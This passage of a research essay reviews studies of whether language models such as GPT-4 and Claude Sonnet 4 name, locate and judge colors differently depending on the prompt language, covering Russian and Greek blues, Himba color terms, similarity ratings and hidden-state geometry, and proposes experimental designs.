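An index of 0.54 between GPT-4 and Russian speakers is hard to interpret by itself. English and Russian speakers' own maps matched at 0.55 in the free-naming experiment, so a translated English map might do about as well as GPT-4. The two scores are this close partly by coincidence, because the experiments used different procedures and participants, but GPT-4 could still plausibly have scored 0.54 without learning anything specific to Russian.

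The decisive question is whether GPT-4's Russian map is closer to Russian speakers than to English speakers. Answering it properly takes four scores, of which Marjieh and colleagues report two:

| | Russian speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked in Russian | 0.54 | not reported |
| GPT-4 asked in English | not reported | 0.59 |

One can combine them into a single number by adding the two scores where the languages match and subtracting the two where they differ:

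$$D = (A_{RR} + A_{EE}) - (A_{RE} + A_{ER})$$

Here $A_{RE}$ is the index between the model's Russian map and the English speakers' map, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If GPT-4 had one map with two sets of labels, the two rows of the table would be identical and *D* would be 0. The two known scores add up to 1.13, so if the missing scores were both 0.45, *D* would be 0.23, which would be good evidence that the model's categories follow the language of the question.

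The Russian row alone would be less reliable than *D*, because one group's map may be easier to match than the other's. The Russian speakers' map is based on fewer answers per chip, so it probably contains more random error, which would lower every score measured against it. This effect largely cancels out in *D*.

Marjieh and colleagues note that the index can compare maps with different vocabularies, such as English and Russian, but do not report the two missing scores. Niedermann and colleagues used the index to compare speakers with other speakers, but compared GPT-4 with speakers by the number and frequency of color names. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the crossed comparison for any model. Running it for GPT-4 would take little work because Marjieh and colleagues have released their data.

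Even a clearly positive *D* could result from the list of color words rather than the language of the question. The Russian list has two words for blue, so GPT-4's Russian map might fit Russian speakers better because it has a boundary within blue. To check this, researchers could ask the model in English to choose from a translation of the Russian list, with *light blue* and *dark blue* on it. If the resulting map fitted Russian speakers just as well, the list would explain the better fit.

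The overall index may also be too coarse, since it barely reflects distinctions among the blues. Italians divide the blues into *blu*, *azzurro* and *celeste*, yet their map matches the English speakers' map (0.59) almost as well as the maps of two groups of Italians match each other (0.61).

A sharper method would use only the pairs of chips that the two groups of speakers treat differently, such as a light and a dark blue that share a name in English but not in Russian. The model's map must agree with one group or the other on each pair, so its agreement with Russian speakers would range from 0%, if it used the English speakers' map, to 100%, if it used the Russian speakers' map. Researchers could then measure how much this percentage changes when they ask the same model in Russian instead of English.

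### Models that take images

GPT-4V, which was shown the colors, also used more names than people in most languages. Its numbers are hard to compare with the others because Niedermann and colleagues had only one answer per chip from it, and they merged rare names and spelling variants for people and GPT-4 but not for GPT-4V.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* covers smaller models in more detail. The researchers showed 957 plain colored images to six models, five of them from Chinese developers, and collected 100 names for each image. They did this in ten languages and allowed short descriptions such as *light blue*. The number of names that all six models used was 22 in Chinese, 21 in English, 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 each in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 each in French, Japanese and Korean.

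The researchers conclude that these gaps come from differences in training data, not language family. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French all descend from Latin, yet Spanish has about twice as many shared names as the other three. Training data is a plausible cause because models from Chinese developers have probably seen more Chinese and English than other languages. But the study did not measure how much material the models had seen in each language, so the researchers inferred this explanation from the ranking.

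The ranking is sensitive to how names are counted. A name counts only if every model uses it, so one model that is weak in Portuguese can keep a word off the Portuguese list. That list contains *azul-marinho* (navy) and *verde claro* (light green), but not plain *azul* (blue) or *verde* (green). The German list has no *grün* (green). These are among the most common color words in both languages, and the models do use them, so they are missing because of the counting method. The researchers acknowledge that adding a less capable model shrinks the lists. The Spanish lead also depends on counting descriptions such as *azul claro* (light blue) and *verde oscuro* (dark green). Without them, Spanish has eight shared names, one fewer than German.

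The number of shared names is also weak evidence of where the boundaries lie. All the models used *azzurro* in Italian, for example, but the researchers did not check whether the models used it for the colors that Italians call *azzurro*. They compared the models with human naming only in English, where the models' names for the 330 Munsell chips agreed with two computer simulations of human color naming on 64% to 83% of chips. They made no such comparison in the other languages, so the models' Spanish and Italian maps may be as similar to each other as those of Spanish and Italian speakers are.

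The study also shows that the part of a model that handles language affects how the model names colors in images. The researchers compared four versions of the model InternVL, which process images identically but have language parts of different sizes. In English, the 21 shared names made up 73% of answers with the smallest language part, 60% with one eight times as large, and 79% with the largest. *Brown* fell from 10% with the smallest to 3% with the one eight times as large. Showing a model the color as an image therefore does not remove the influence of the text it learned from.

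### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 22-language experiment on models released in 2026. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models, including Google's Gemini 2.0, on the 330 chips, but only in English. Many did poorly, and the best came close to matching English speakers. Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Colour in Translation*, found no systematic benchmark for color naming in several languages and built one, but it tests how well a model translates color names. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, from October 2026, uses color names in eleven languages and examines what happens inside the models instead of the maps they produce.

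Newer models may well follow each language's speakers more closely than GPT-4 did, or overuse turquoise less. However, a rerun on the same chips could be misleading, because the speakers' maps from both experiments are now on the web and a recent model may have learned from them. Researchers could avoid this by choosing colors that are not on the Munsell grid and asking speakers to name them too.

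## Do models know which color a word means to its speakers?

A naming map records which word a model chooses for each color, but not which color it would choose for a word such as Greek *ble* (dark blue). In *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas and colleagues tested this second direction with Claude Sonnet 4 (released by Anthropic in 2025). Claude mostly gave the same color for corresponding words in different languages, and its colors were on average far from the ones speakers agree on most. The researchers conclude that Claude applies one universal set of colors to every language. The repeated colors are better evidence for this than the size of the errors, because Claude's errors were about as large for English as for Greek.

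### How speakers use the words

To score a model's answers, the researchers needed to know which colors people use each word for. They collected names for 600 colors, both dull and vivid, from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, a dialect of Herero from northwestern Namibia. People could answer in several words. After cleaning, 70,052 answers remained. Nearly half came from 55 Himba speakers, who each named all 600 colors on calibrated tablets. The 598 American participants used their own screens and together gave about 20 answers per color.

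The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts how likely speakers are to use each name for any color. They applied it to a grid of 7,072 colors and called a name indispensable if it was the most likely name for at least four of them. American English had 47 indispensable names, British English 32, French 27, Greek 32 and Himba 7. These counts depend partly on the statistical method. One alternative gave 32 names for American English and 34 for British English, so the gap between the two may not be reliable. Himba had six or seven names under every method, so its small vocabulary is a solid finding.

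For each name, the researchers also identified a focal color, the sample that accounted for the largest share of the name's uses. They inferred it from the naming answers, whereas fieldworkers in the World Color Survey asked participants to point to a best example. Each color received only about 20 answers, so the focal color of a less common English name may depend on a few people.

*Augmenting a colour lexicon* (Mylonas, Caparos and Davidoff, 2022) lists the seven Himba names: *serandu* (roughly red), *burou* (blue), *grine* (green), *dumbu* (yellow), *zoozu* (black), *vapa* (white) and *vinde* (brown). A 2005 study had found only five categories, with *burou* covering both green and blue. Only 2 of the 31 people in that study used *grine*, compared with 51 of 55 in the 2022 study. For greenish colors, younger speakers chose *grine* over *burou* about 83% of the time and older speakers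 about 55%. Colors that were once the clearest examples of *burou* now lie on its border with *grine*. A model that learned *burou* from older research would therefore match it to a color that many speakers no longer call by that name.

### Pairing words by the colors they name

Dictionaries can pair words that speakers use for different colors. Mylonas and colleagues instead paired names according to how people had used them, with a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the share of one word's uses that falls on each color, $Q$ the same for the other word, and $M$ the average of the two:

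$$JSD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The divergence is 0 if people use both words for the same colors in the same proportions, and 1 if the words have no color in common. Suppose people use one word equally often for a pale and a medium blue, and another equally often for the same medium blue and a dark blue. Half of each word's uses are for the medium blue, and the divergence is 0.5.

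Nineteen bilingual speakers rated 202 of the resulting translation pairs from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The average was 0.80, with 0.98 for basic color terms and 0.71 for other names. The score for basic terms is reassuring, but the check was small. Only 12 of the speakers compared different languages, because the other seven judged translations between American and British English. One of the five who judged French had only basic French, and no one judged Himba.

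### The test of Claude Sonnet 4

In August and September 2025, the researchers asked Claude to translate each of the 138 indispensable names from the four written vocabularies into the other three languages and Himba, which makes 552 translations. In the same conversation, they then asked for the best RGB example of each translated word. RGB values are hex codes written as ordinary numbers from 0 to 255, so (0, 0, 255) is the same as #0000FF.

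The researchers scored the words with chrF++, which measures how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with the expected one. A perfect match scores 100. They scored the colors by the distance, ΔE, between Claude's color and the speakers' focal color, using a newer color space than CIELAB. In that space, a ΔE of 1 is about the smallest visible difference, and they regard anything above 10 as very large.

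| Language translated into | Indispensable names | Word match (chrF++) | Color error (ΔE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 47 | 73.2 | 16.9 |
| British English | 32 | 67.2 | 19.3 |
| French | 27 | 54.6 | 16.9 |
| Greek | 32 | 54.3 | 18.6 |
| Himba | 7 | 28.9 | 28.1 |

The word scores understate how well Claude translated, because chrF++ penalizes synonyms. *Navy blue* scores only 26 if the expected answer is *dark blue*, and *cyan* scores 0 against *turquoise*. Between American and British English, 39% of the translations got low scores although they meant the same thing. The researchers defend the measure by citing its strong correlation (0.83) with the bilingual speakers' ratings, but those speakers rated the expected translations, not Claude's. The correlation therefore mainly shows that Claude did best on words with an obvious counterpart.

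Claude's Himba was clearly poor. It scored 49 when translating into Himba from British English and below 4 when translating from Greek, probably because most writing about Himba color words is in English. The researchers had also planned to have Claude translate from Himba, but it consistently failed.

Finding the right word was only weakly related to finding the right color. Across all the translations, the word match score explained less than 10% of the variation in color error. Basic color terms scored 35 points higher than other names on word match, but their color error was only slightly smaller, at 18.1 compared with 21.9.

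### Why the average error is weak evidence

Claude's error was slightly larger for British English than for Greek, and the errors for American English and French were nearly equal. If Claude were applying English colors to other languages, its answers should fit English speakers much better than Greek speakers, so most of the error in these languages must have some other source.

A model that gives the same color for corresponding words in two languages can still have a small error in both. If the words' focal colors are a distance *d* apart, an answer halfway between them is off by *d*/2 in each language, so a distance of 6 gives an error of 3. The researchers' own data suggest that such distances can be very small, at least between close relatives such as American and British English, where the average positions of ten basic terms differed by only 1.6.

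Errors of 17 to 19 also look less extreme compared with the differences between studies of people. The American English focal colors differed from those in an earlier English color thesaurus by 12.1 on average, or by 8.9 for the basic terms alone. Participants in the thesaurus study saw colors on a white background instead of gray, which changes how dark colors look. Claude's error of 16.9 for American English is about 1.4 times the 12.1 average. The researchers describe Claude's errors as two to four times as large as the differences from existing models, but that range is partly based on average positions, which are more stable than single best examples.

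The Himba error of 28 is harder to interpret. All 138 names had to be translated into Himba, which has only seven indispensable color names. If Claude translates both *turquoise* and *navy blue* as *burou* and each time gives the color of the English word, the benchmark compares two very different colors with one focal color. At least one must be far from that focal color, even though Himba speakers may call both *burou*. Claude may also have known nothing about some of the words. When the researchers asked directly for the colors of Himba names, it replied that it did not know enough, yet it gave colors for Himba words it had just produced as translations. Those colors probably came from the original English, French or Greek words.

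### The same blue in every language

The researchers' best evidence is that Claude gave mostly identical RGB values for corresponding names in different languages. For example, it answered (0, 0, 255) for English *blue*, French *bleu* and Greek *ble*. These identical answers show directly that Claude did not adjust for the language, so the result does not depend on noisy estimates of focal colors. According to the researchers, speakers of English, French, Greek and Himba do have different focal blues.

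However, the procedure made identical answers more likely. The published instructions are in English, and the original word was still in the conversation when Claude chose a color for the translation. A stricter test would be to ask in Greek for the color of *ble*, in a new conversation with no other language.

Asking for RGB values may also have led Claude to answer as a web designer would. *CSS/Properties/color/keywords*, from the web standards body W3C, lists *blue* as exactly (0, 0, 255), *green* as (0, 128, 0) and *navy* as (0, 0, 128). These values have appeared on web pages for decades, so a model asked for the color code of *blue* will probably repeat the standard one. The values were never meant to describe how people use the words. In a note for the web standard, Lilley (2020) explained that the names were included because they were already in wide use, "not because they are good."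 For instance, the web color *darkgray* is lighter than *gray*.

A web convention would explain why the errors were so similar across languages. Pure screen blue, (0, 0, 255), is dark, at about level 3 on Munsell's ten-step lightness scale. In the 2022 Himba data from Mylonas and colleagues, the surest example of *burou* on the Munsell grid is at level 5, close to the best example of English *blue*. Two levels of lightness are about 20 units on the scale used to score Claude, so answering (0, 0, 255) would miss both *burou* and *blue* by roughly 20 from lightness alone. That answer may suit Greek *ble*, which means dark blue, better than English *blue*.

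Web colors cannot explain all of Claude's answers, because many of the 138 names, such as *mustard* and *lilac*, are not on the standard list. Researchers could check how much they explain by comparing each answer with the list, or by having Claude choose from color samples instead of writing a code. *GenColorBench* tests image generators with prompts that use both web colors and names from ISCC-NBS, an older dictionary that assigns English names to regions of Munsell's system. The results varied considerably between models.

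Models still make errors when tested without the codes. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) tested 162 models that score how well an image matches a text. The models ranked the 480 colors of a board game for each of 100 words, and 316 people with normal color vision chose from the same colors. The models came close to people's choices for concrete things such as foods and plants, but they did worse on abstract words, for which they often chose blue by default. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly matched *tractor* with yellow, the color of a tractor in a popular Spanish song. The color people associate with a word can therefore depend on their community's songs as well as on what they see. However, few of the words tested are color names, and the experiment was not designed to compare languages.

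### What a translation cannot preserve

Some of the difficulty lies in the languages, and no model could overcome it. "Translate blue to Greek" has no single correct answer because Greek separates light blue (*galazio*) from dark blue (*ble*). Without context to show which one the English speaker meant, either choice will be wrong for some of the colors that English speakers call blue. In the other direction, *light blue* preserves the color of *galazio* fairly well, but it turns an everyday Greek word into a phrase where English speakers would often just say *blue*.

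With Himba, the loss is larger. Mylonas and colleagues list nine American English names that all correspond to *burou*: *light blue*, *sky blue*, *blue*, *navy blue*, *teal*, *dark teal*, *cyan*, *turquoise* and *aqua*. Translating *sky blue* as *burou* is correct, but a second translator who sees only *burou* cannot recover *sky blue*. If all nine names were equally likely, the missing information would amount to

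$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.2 \text{ bits},$$

or slightly more than three yes-or-no questions. For *blue* into Greek, with two equally likely options, it would be 1 bit. In practice the options are not equally likely, so a good guess recovers some of the loss. A translator could also add a description, but it would be longer than anything Himba speakers normally say, since they used no modifiers such as "light" or "dark" in the naming task.

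The researchers also followed names through a chain of translations from American English to British English, Greek, French and finally Himba. About 83% of the coverage remained. Distinctions between colors can still be lost, because coverage only requires a sufficiently similar counterpart at each step. For example, *navy blue* and *turquoise* can both count as covered although both end up as *burou*.

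A photograph, a named object or a color sample would settle most of these cases. A follow-up paper, *Colour Spinner* (Sinkeviciute, Stutters and colleagues, 2026), presents a tool that shows a color next to its names in different languages and indicates how uncertain each translation is. A model could solve the same problem in words by prompting the user to specify light or dark blue before translating "blue" into Greek.

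### One best example, two sets of boundaries

GPT-4 uses different color categories in different languages, at least to some extent, while Claude gives nearly the same colors for translated words. These results do not contradict each other, because they come from different models and concern different properties of a word. Nobody appears to have run both tasks on the same model.

Asking a model for the best example of a color word cannot reveal where the category ends. In a hypothetical set of ten blues numbered from lightest to darkest, English speakers call all ten *blue*, while Greek speakers call the first five *galazio* and the last five *ble*. Number 7 could still be the best example of both *blue* and *ble*. A model that chose it for both words would be right, and it could also divide the blues exactly as Greek speakers do when asked to name them. People's best examples agree more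 closely across languages than their category boundaries do, so a model with a single set of best examples for all languages will often be nearly right.

It also matters whether the task goes from color to word or from word to color. A model that names colors in Greek has to choose between *galazio* and *ble*, a distinction that English does not require, but a model that starts from *ble* can translate it as *blue* and give the color it associates with the English word. The most informative item in the benchmark would therefore be *galazio*, which has no one-word English equivalent. Researchers could also ask for the lightest and darkest colors that still count as *ble*, or show the model all 600 colors and ask whether *ble* is a good name for each. The answers would show the category's full extent, and researchers could compare them with how Greek speakers used the word.

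*Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* describes a small 2018 network trained on colors paired with people's descriptions of them in English and Chinese. In naming the 330 colors of the World Color Survey, the network preserved the main contrasts of each language instead of averaging them, although each language had some influence on the other. Training on both languages at once therefore does not by itself produce a universal set of colors. Unlike most text on the web, this network's training data linked each description to the color that a speaker had in view.

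Mylonas and colleagues attribute Claude's errors to training on text alone, but Claude Sonnet 4 also accepts images, and the test didn't show it any colors. They mention that preliminary work with other models suggests similar results, though the published results cover only Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a later model, but there is some reason to expect different results. Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, compared OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o with more than 10,000 Japanese participants. The task was to choose, from lists of ten words, the word that people most associate with each of 17 colors. Newer models predicted the most popular choice better, and GPT-4o did best, although clear differences from people remained.

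## Do similarity judgments change with the language of the question?

Naming a color and giving the best example of a color word both depend on vocabulary, so a model's Russian and English answers can differ even if it treats the colors the same way. Asking the model to rate how alike two colors are from 0 to 100 removes this problem, because it can give the same numbers in either language. If it rates a dark and a light blue as less alike in Russian than in English, the difference cannot come from the vocabulary available for the answer.

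As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of any model's color similarity judgments across prompt languages. The color similarity ratings collected from models seem to come from English prompts only. Studies in which researchers asked models in Chinese and English which objects belong together and why people behave as they do have produced conflicting results.

### Color similarity in English

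Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 14 colors across the spectrum, which people had rated in an older study. Each prompt gave two hex codes, a scale from 0 to 1, and three example pairs with people's ratings. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair. GPT-4's averages had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, where 1 is a perfect match, and every model had a correlation above 0.6.

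The researchers then added nine intermediate colors to fill the gaps and used GPT-4's ratings to make a map on which similar colors lie close together. The map resembled the color wheel.

GPT-4 may have produced these ratings by naming the colors internally and comparing the names. When the researchers replaced the hex codes with English color terms such as *azure* and *amber*, the correlation fell only to 0.79. It was 0.77 with pictures of the colors, although GPT-4V rated each pair only once and was given no examples. Even lists of words that British participants associated with each color gave a correlation of 0.53.

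Unlike its color naming, GPT-4's similarity ratings held up when the researchers gave the colors as CIELAB coordinates. GPT-4 can evidently judge similarity without finding the right name, perhaps by comparing the coordinates directly, which suggests that names do not fully explain its ratings.

A correlation of 0.84 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a simple formula for color difference does fairly well too. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) therefore devised a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. The test is whether one can tell which color is which from the similarity ratings alone.

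The researchers began with two tables of similarity ratings for all 4,278 pairs of 93 colors. One table held the average ratings of 426 people with typical color vision, and the other held GPT-4's averages over five runs. Both used a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), which the researchers rescaled to 0–1. Without using any labels, a computer then matched the colors in one table to those in the other, searching for the match that made the distances agree best.

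Suppose, for example, that people put red and orange 0.2 apart, orange and green 0.5 apart, and red and green 0.7 apart. The model's table has three unlabeled colors, with X and Y 0.7 apart, X and Z 0.5 apart, and Y and Z 0.2 apart. If X is green, Y is red and Z is orange, all three distances agree. If X is red, Y is orange and Z is green, the squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The first matching is better, and it can be found from the distances alone, without knowing the labels.

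With 93 colors there are far too many matchings to try them all, so the method allows partial matches and improves them gradually. It looks for the weights Γ that minimize

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between colors *i* and *j* for people, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between *k* and *l* for the model, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is roughly the probability that *i* and *k* are the same color. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the smallest total. They restored the labels only after choosing this result, then counted how many colors the method had matched to themselves.

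| Compared with people | Correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB color difference | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distance between RGB values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4's ratings identified 85 of the 93 colors and the CIELAB formula only four, so GPT-4 was not simply calculating a standard color difference. The ratings of the 257 participants with red-green color blindness identified only seven colors, so by this measure GPT-4 was much closer than they were to people with typical vision.

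However, the matching rate would be a poor measure of a language effect. GPT-4's correlation with people is only 0.06 higher than the CIELAB formula's, but its matching rate is about 20 times as high. A measure that changes so abruptly is suited to comparing whole structures and is of little use for estimating the size of a shift at one boundary.

Kawakita and colleagues point out that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English. This overlap may have contributed to the close match, and they leave other languages to future research. In a follow-up, *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi applied the same method to sixteen vision networks. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, came closest to human judgments. This result is consistent with language helping to shape similarity judgments, but it doesn't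 show whether the choice of language matters.

### How to run the test in Russian and English

Comparing how well a model agrees with speakers of different languages can mislead, as a study of word meanings shows. *Separated by an Un-common Language* (2015) compares simple language models, each trained on one language, with people's ratings of word pairs in several languages. Some ratings measured association (*coffee* and *cup*) and others similarity (*mug* and *cup*). For association, in seven of eight cases, models agreed best with speakers of the language they had learned from. For similarity, they all agreed best with the German ratings, whatever language they had learned from.

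German speakers' similarity ratings were evidently easier to predict. As with naming maps, researchers therefore need to compare both sets of a model's color ratings with those of both groups of speakers.

The colors should be a series of blues from dark to light, separated by equal steps of ΔE. Pairs that are the same distance apart then fall into two groups: those that share a Russian name and those with one *siniy* and one *goluboy*. The same model rates every pair in Russian and in English. The effect of the Russian categories, *E*, then has the same form as in the comparison with two greens, with blues that share a name as a closer control and *s* as the average rating:

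$$E = (s^{same}_{Russian} - s^{across}_{Russian}) - (s^{same}_{English} - s^{across}_{English})$$

This control also guards against the problem with dark blues that Martinovic and colleagues identified. If ΔE understates or overstates the difference between two dark blues, the error is the same in both languages and cancels out.

The following ratings are invented, but they show what different explanations predict:

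| Explanation | Russian, same name | Russian, across boundary | English, same pairs as first column | English, same pairs as second column | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings depend only on color difference | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Ratings are lower in Russian for all colors | 65 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| The model separates light from dark blue in every language | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
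| The model separates them only in Russian | 70 | 55 | 70 | 70 | 15 |

The third explanation is plausible because a model learns from Russian, Greek and English together and could apply a distinction from one language to all of them. In that case, the Russian ratings alone would look like a Whorfian effect, and a reader would need the English ratings to see that the prompt language made no difference.

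The test should also include pairs that straddle the boundary between blue and green. Both languages have different words for blue and green, so a model whose ratings respond to color names at all should rate these pairs as less similar in both languages. If it does not, a value of zero for *E* would be little evidence about Russian in particular.

Russian and English speakers need to rate the same pairs, because the human effect may be small or absent. If *E* were 2 for people and 15 for a model, the model would exaggerate the difference between the languages, and its judgments would be less human-like than those of a model with no effect.

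The wording of the question needs care even though the answers are numbers. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports how seven models rated humans and AI on several qualities in Chinese and English. For productivity and emotional perceptiveness, the ratings of humans and AI differed clearly only in English. But translating the Chinese terms back into English showed that their meanings differed from the original English terms. The Chinese word for productive, *gāoxiào*, stresses efficiency over output. Russian has several words for "similar", such as *pokhozhiy* and *skhodny*, so the experiment should use more than one.

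The instructions before the question should also be in the language being tested. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) compares prompts entirely in Dutch or Chinese with prompts that put English instructions before a Dutch or Chinese question. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen differed more between Dutch and Chinese than those from Meta's Llama, especially when the instructions were in English. It is best to leave out example ratings like those Marjieh and colleagues supplied, because they could pull the answers in both languages toward the same values.

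A positive *E* would not answer Pinker's objection that the model is judging the names rather than the colors. Researchers could test this by asking the model in English to call each color *light blue* or *dark blue* before rating the pair. If similarity ratings then dropped across the boundary as much as with the Russian prompt, having two labels would be enough to explain the Russian result.

The same colors could also be used in a grouping task. The task would show the model three blues, with the middle one equally far from the other two, and ask which two belong together. If the middle blue and only one of the others are *siniy*, a model guided by Russian names will pick those two. Researchers have given models this kind of task in Chinese and English, but with objects instead of colors.

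### Grouping and reasoning in Chinese and English

The Chinese-English experiments test cultural habits rather than differences in vocabulary. Given a seagull, the sky and a dog, Americans tend to pair the seagull with the dog because both are animals. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies. Psychologists call the first style analytic and the second holistic. Chinese and English both have words for all three items, so a shift in a model's answers between the two languages would show that the prompt language affects its judgments, but not that differences in color categories would affect them.

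The best-known positive result comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers found that GPT-4 gave more holistic and more group-oriented answers in Chinese than in English, as did ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes the tasks, which the researchers ran 100 times in each language.

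Three tasks measured reasoning style and did not involve grouping objects. In the first, the models read about someone's behavior and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it. They gave more weight to circumstances in Chinese than in English. In the second, they judged valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. They accepted the logic more often in English. In the third, they estimated the chance of surprising changes, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults, and gave higher estimates in Chinese.

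Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards." Effect size is usually measured with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A *d* of 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a grouping task in Chinese and English. They ran it 100 times for each combination of model and language, and scored how often the models paired things by relationship instead of category. The average score was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, an effect size (*d*) of 0.03. The researchers suggest that the relationships between such concepts are fixed inside the models regardless of language.

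Their own numbers do not support that explanation. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. Because each average covers two equally large sets of answers, GPT-4o's scores follow by subtraction:

| Relational grouping score | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o (calculated) | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

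The prompt language clearly affected how both models grouped objects, but only GPT-4o's shift resembled the difference between people. ERNIE shifted in the opposite direction. Both shifts are large, with a *d* of about 1.3 for GPT-4o and about 1.1 for ERNIE, and they cancel out in the average.

The other tasks also gave mixed results. When asked why an employee kept arriving late, the models blamed the individual slightly less in Chinese (*d* = 0.23) and the group or situation slightly more (*d* = 0.34), as people do. When describing a picture, they mentioned more objects in English (*d* = 0.36), although Japanese people usually mention more of the background than Americans do. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to give longer answers in English.

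### Why the experiments disagree

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, attribute Lu, Song and Zhang's positive result to a narrow test. Lu, Song and Zhang used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task, and did not release the questions. Asking a question 100 times gives a precise estimate of how a model answers that question, but doesn't show that it would answer similar questions the same way. For color, rating 100 pairs of blues would likewise be more informative than rating one pair 100 times.

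Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 questions for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. The overall effect of language was close to zero in every experiment, with *d* at most 0.045. A few models' answers did shift with language, and the largest shift was in Qwen's judgments about the causes of behavior (*d* = 0.54).

But their instructions may have suppressed the effect they were looking for. The published example prompt includes an instruction not to assume unstated details such as cultural background. In the experiment on the causes of behavior, the models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction made GPT-4's English answers resemble its Chinese ones. Using the same role in both languages would leave little difference between the answers,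 even if language normally affects them.

The effect of the role also suggests that the prompt language may affect answers by indicating who is asking. A question in Chinese is evidence that the person asking is Chinese, and a model may adjust its answer to suit that person. Color ratings could shift in the same way if the model's training data included the fact that Russians distinguish two blues. Researchers could check by asking the model in English to answer as a Russian speaker. If *E* were as large as with a Russian prompt, the model might be using this information to imitate Russians.

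The model's generation may matter too. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) finds that, within the Gemma and Qwen families, answers in different languages become more alike as the models get larger and more capable. The answers also agree more in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Rating the similarity of two hex codes is closer to a calculation than judging why an employee is late, so a current model may well give nearly the same color ratings in Russian and English. A difference seems more likely in GPT-4, an older model that Marjieh and colleagues found to separate the two blues when naming them in Russian.

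## Do the models' internal representations differ by language?

Models represent the same colors differently when people describe them in different languages, and the difference is usually larger near a model's output than at its input. Nobody has shown that these differences match how speakers of each language divide color, and spelling and grammar could produce much the same numbers.

### From text to distances

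A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The list then passes through a series of layers, often about 30. Each layer adds something to it, drawing on the lists for the earlier tokens. If $x_t$ is the current list for the *t*-th token and $F$ stands for the layer's calculations, the layer replaces $x_t$ with

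$$x_t + F(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The list that comes out of any layer is a hidden state. The model uses the last one to predict the next token.

Researchers compare the distances between hidden states for different color words, because a single number in a hidden state means little by itself. If the states for *red* and *orange* are much closer together than those for *red* and *green*, the model represents something about how similar the colors are.

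In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found perceptual structure in the color representations of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They put 18 common English color terms into simple sentences about objects and compared the distances between the models' hidden states with the distances between the colors in CIELAB, a perceptual color space. For these sentences, BERT's best layer reached a rank correlation of 0.24 (1 is a perfect match). When they shuffled the colors, no correlation was statistically significant.

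A much simpler method, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.23, so much of the structure seems to come from which words appear near each other. Warm colors matched CIELAB better than cool ones. In a related test, BERT did worst on chips that people mostly call green or blue, the region where Russian, Greek and Vietnamese differ from English.

### Comparing two languages

Abdou and colleagues tested only English. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* compares languages. A model reads descriptions of a set of colors in one language, such as *light orange* or *dull teal*, and then reads descriptions of the same colors in another. The researchers average the hidden states over each description and make a table of distances for each language. Cross-lingual congruence is a score of how similar the two tables are. They calculate it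 by kernel alignment, which has four steps:

1. Turn each distance *d* into a similarity, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where σ is the median distance. Identical descriptions get 1 and very distant ones get nearly 0.
2. Subtract the row average and the column average from each entry, then add back the average of the whole table.
3. Divide every entry by the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so that the overall size of the numbers does not matter.
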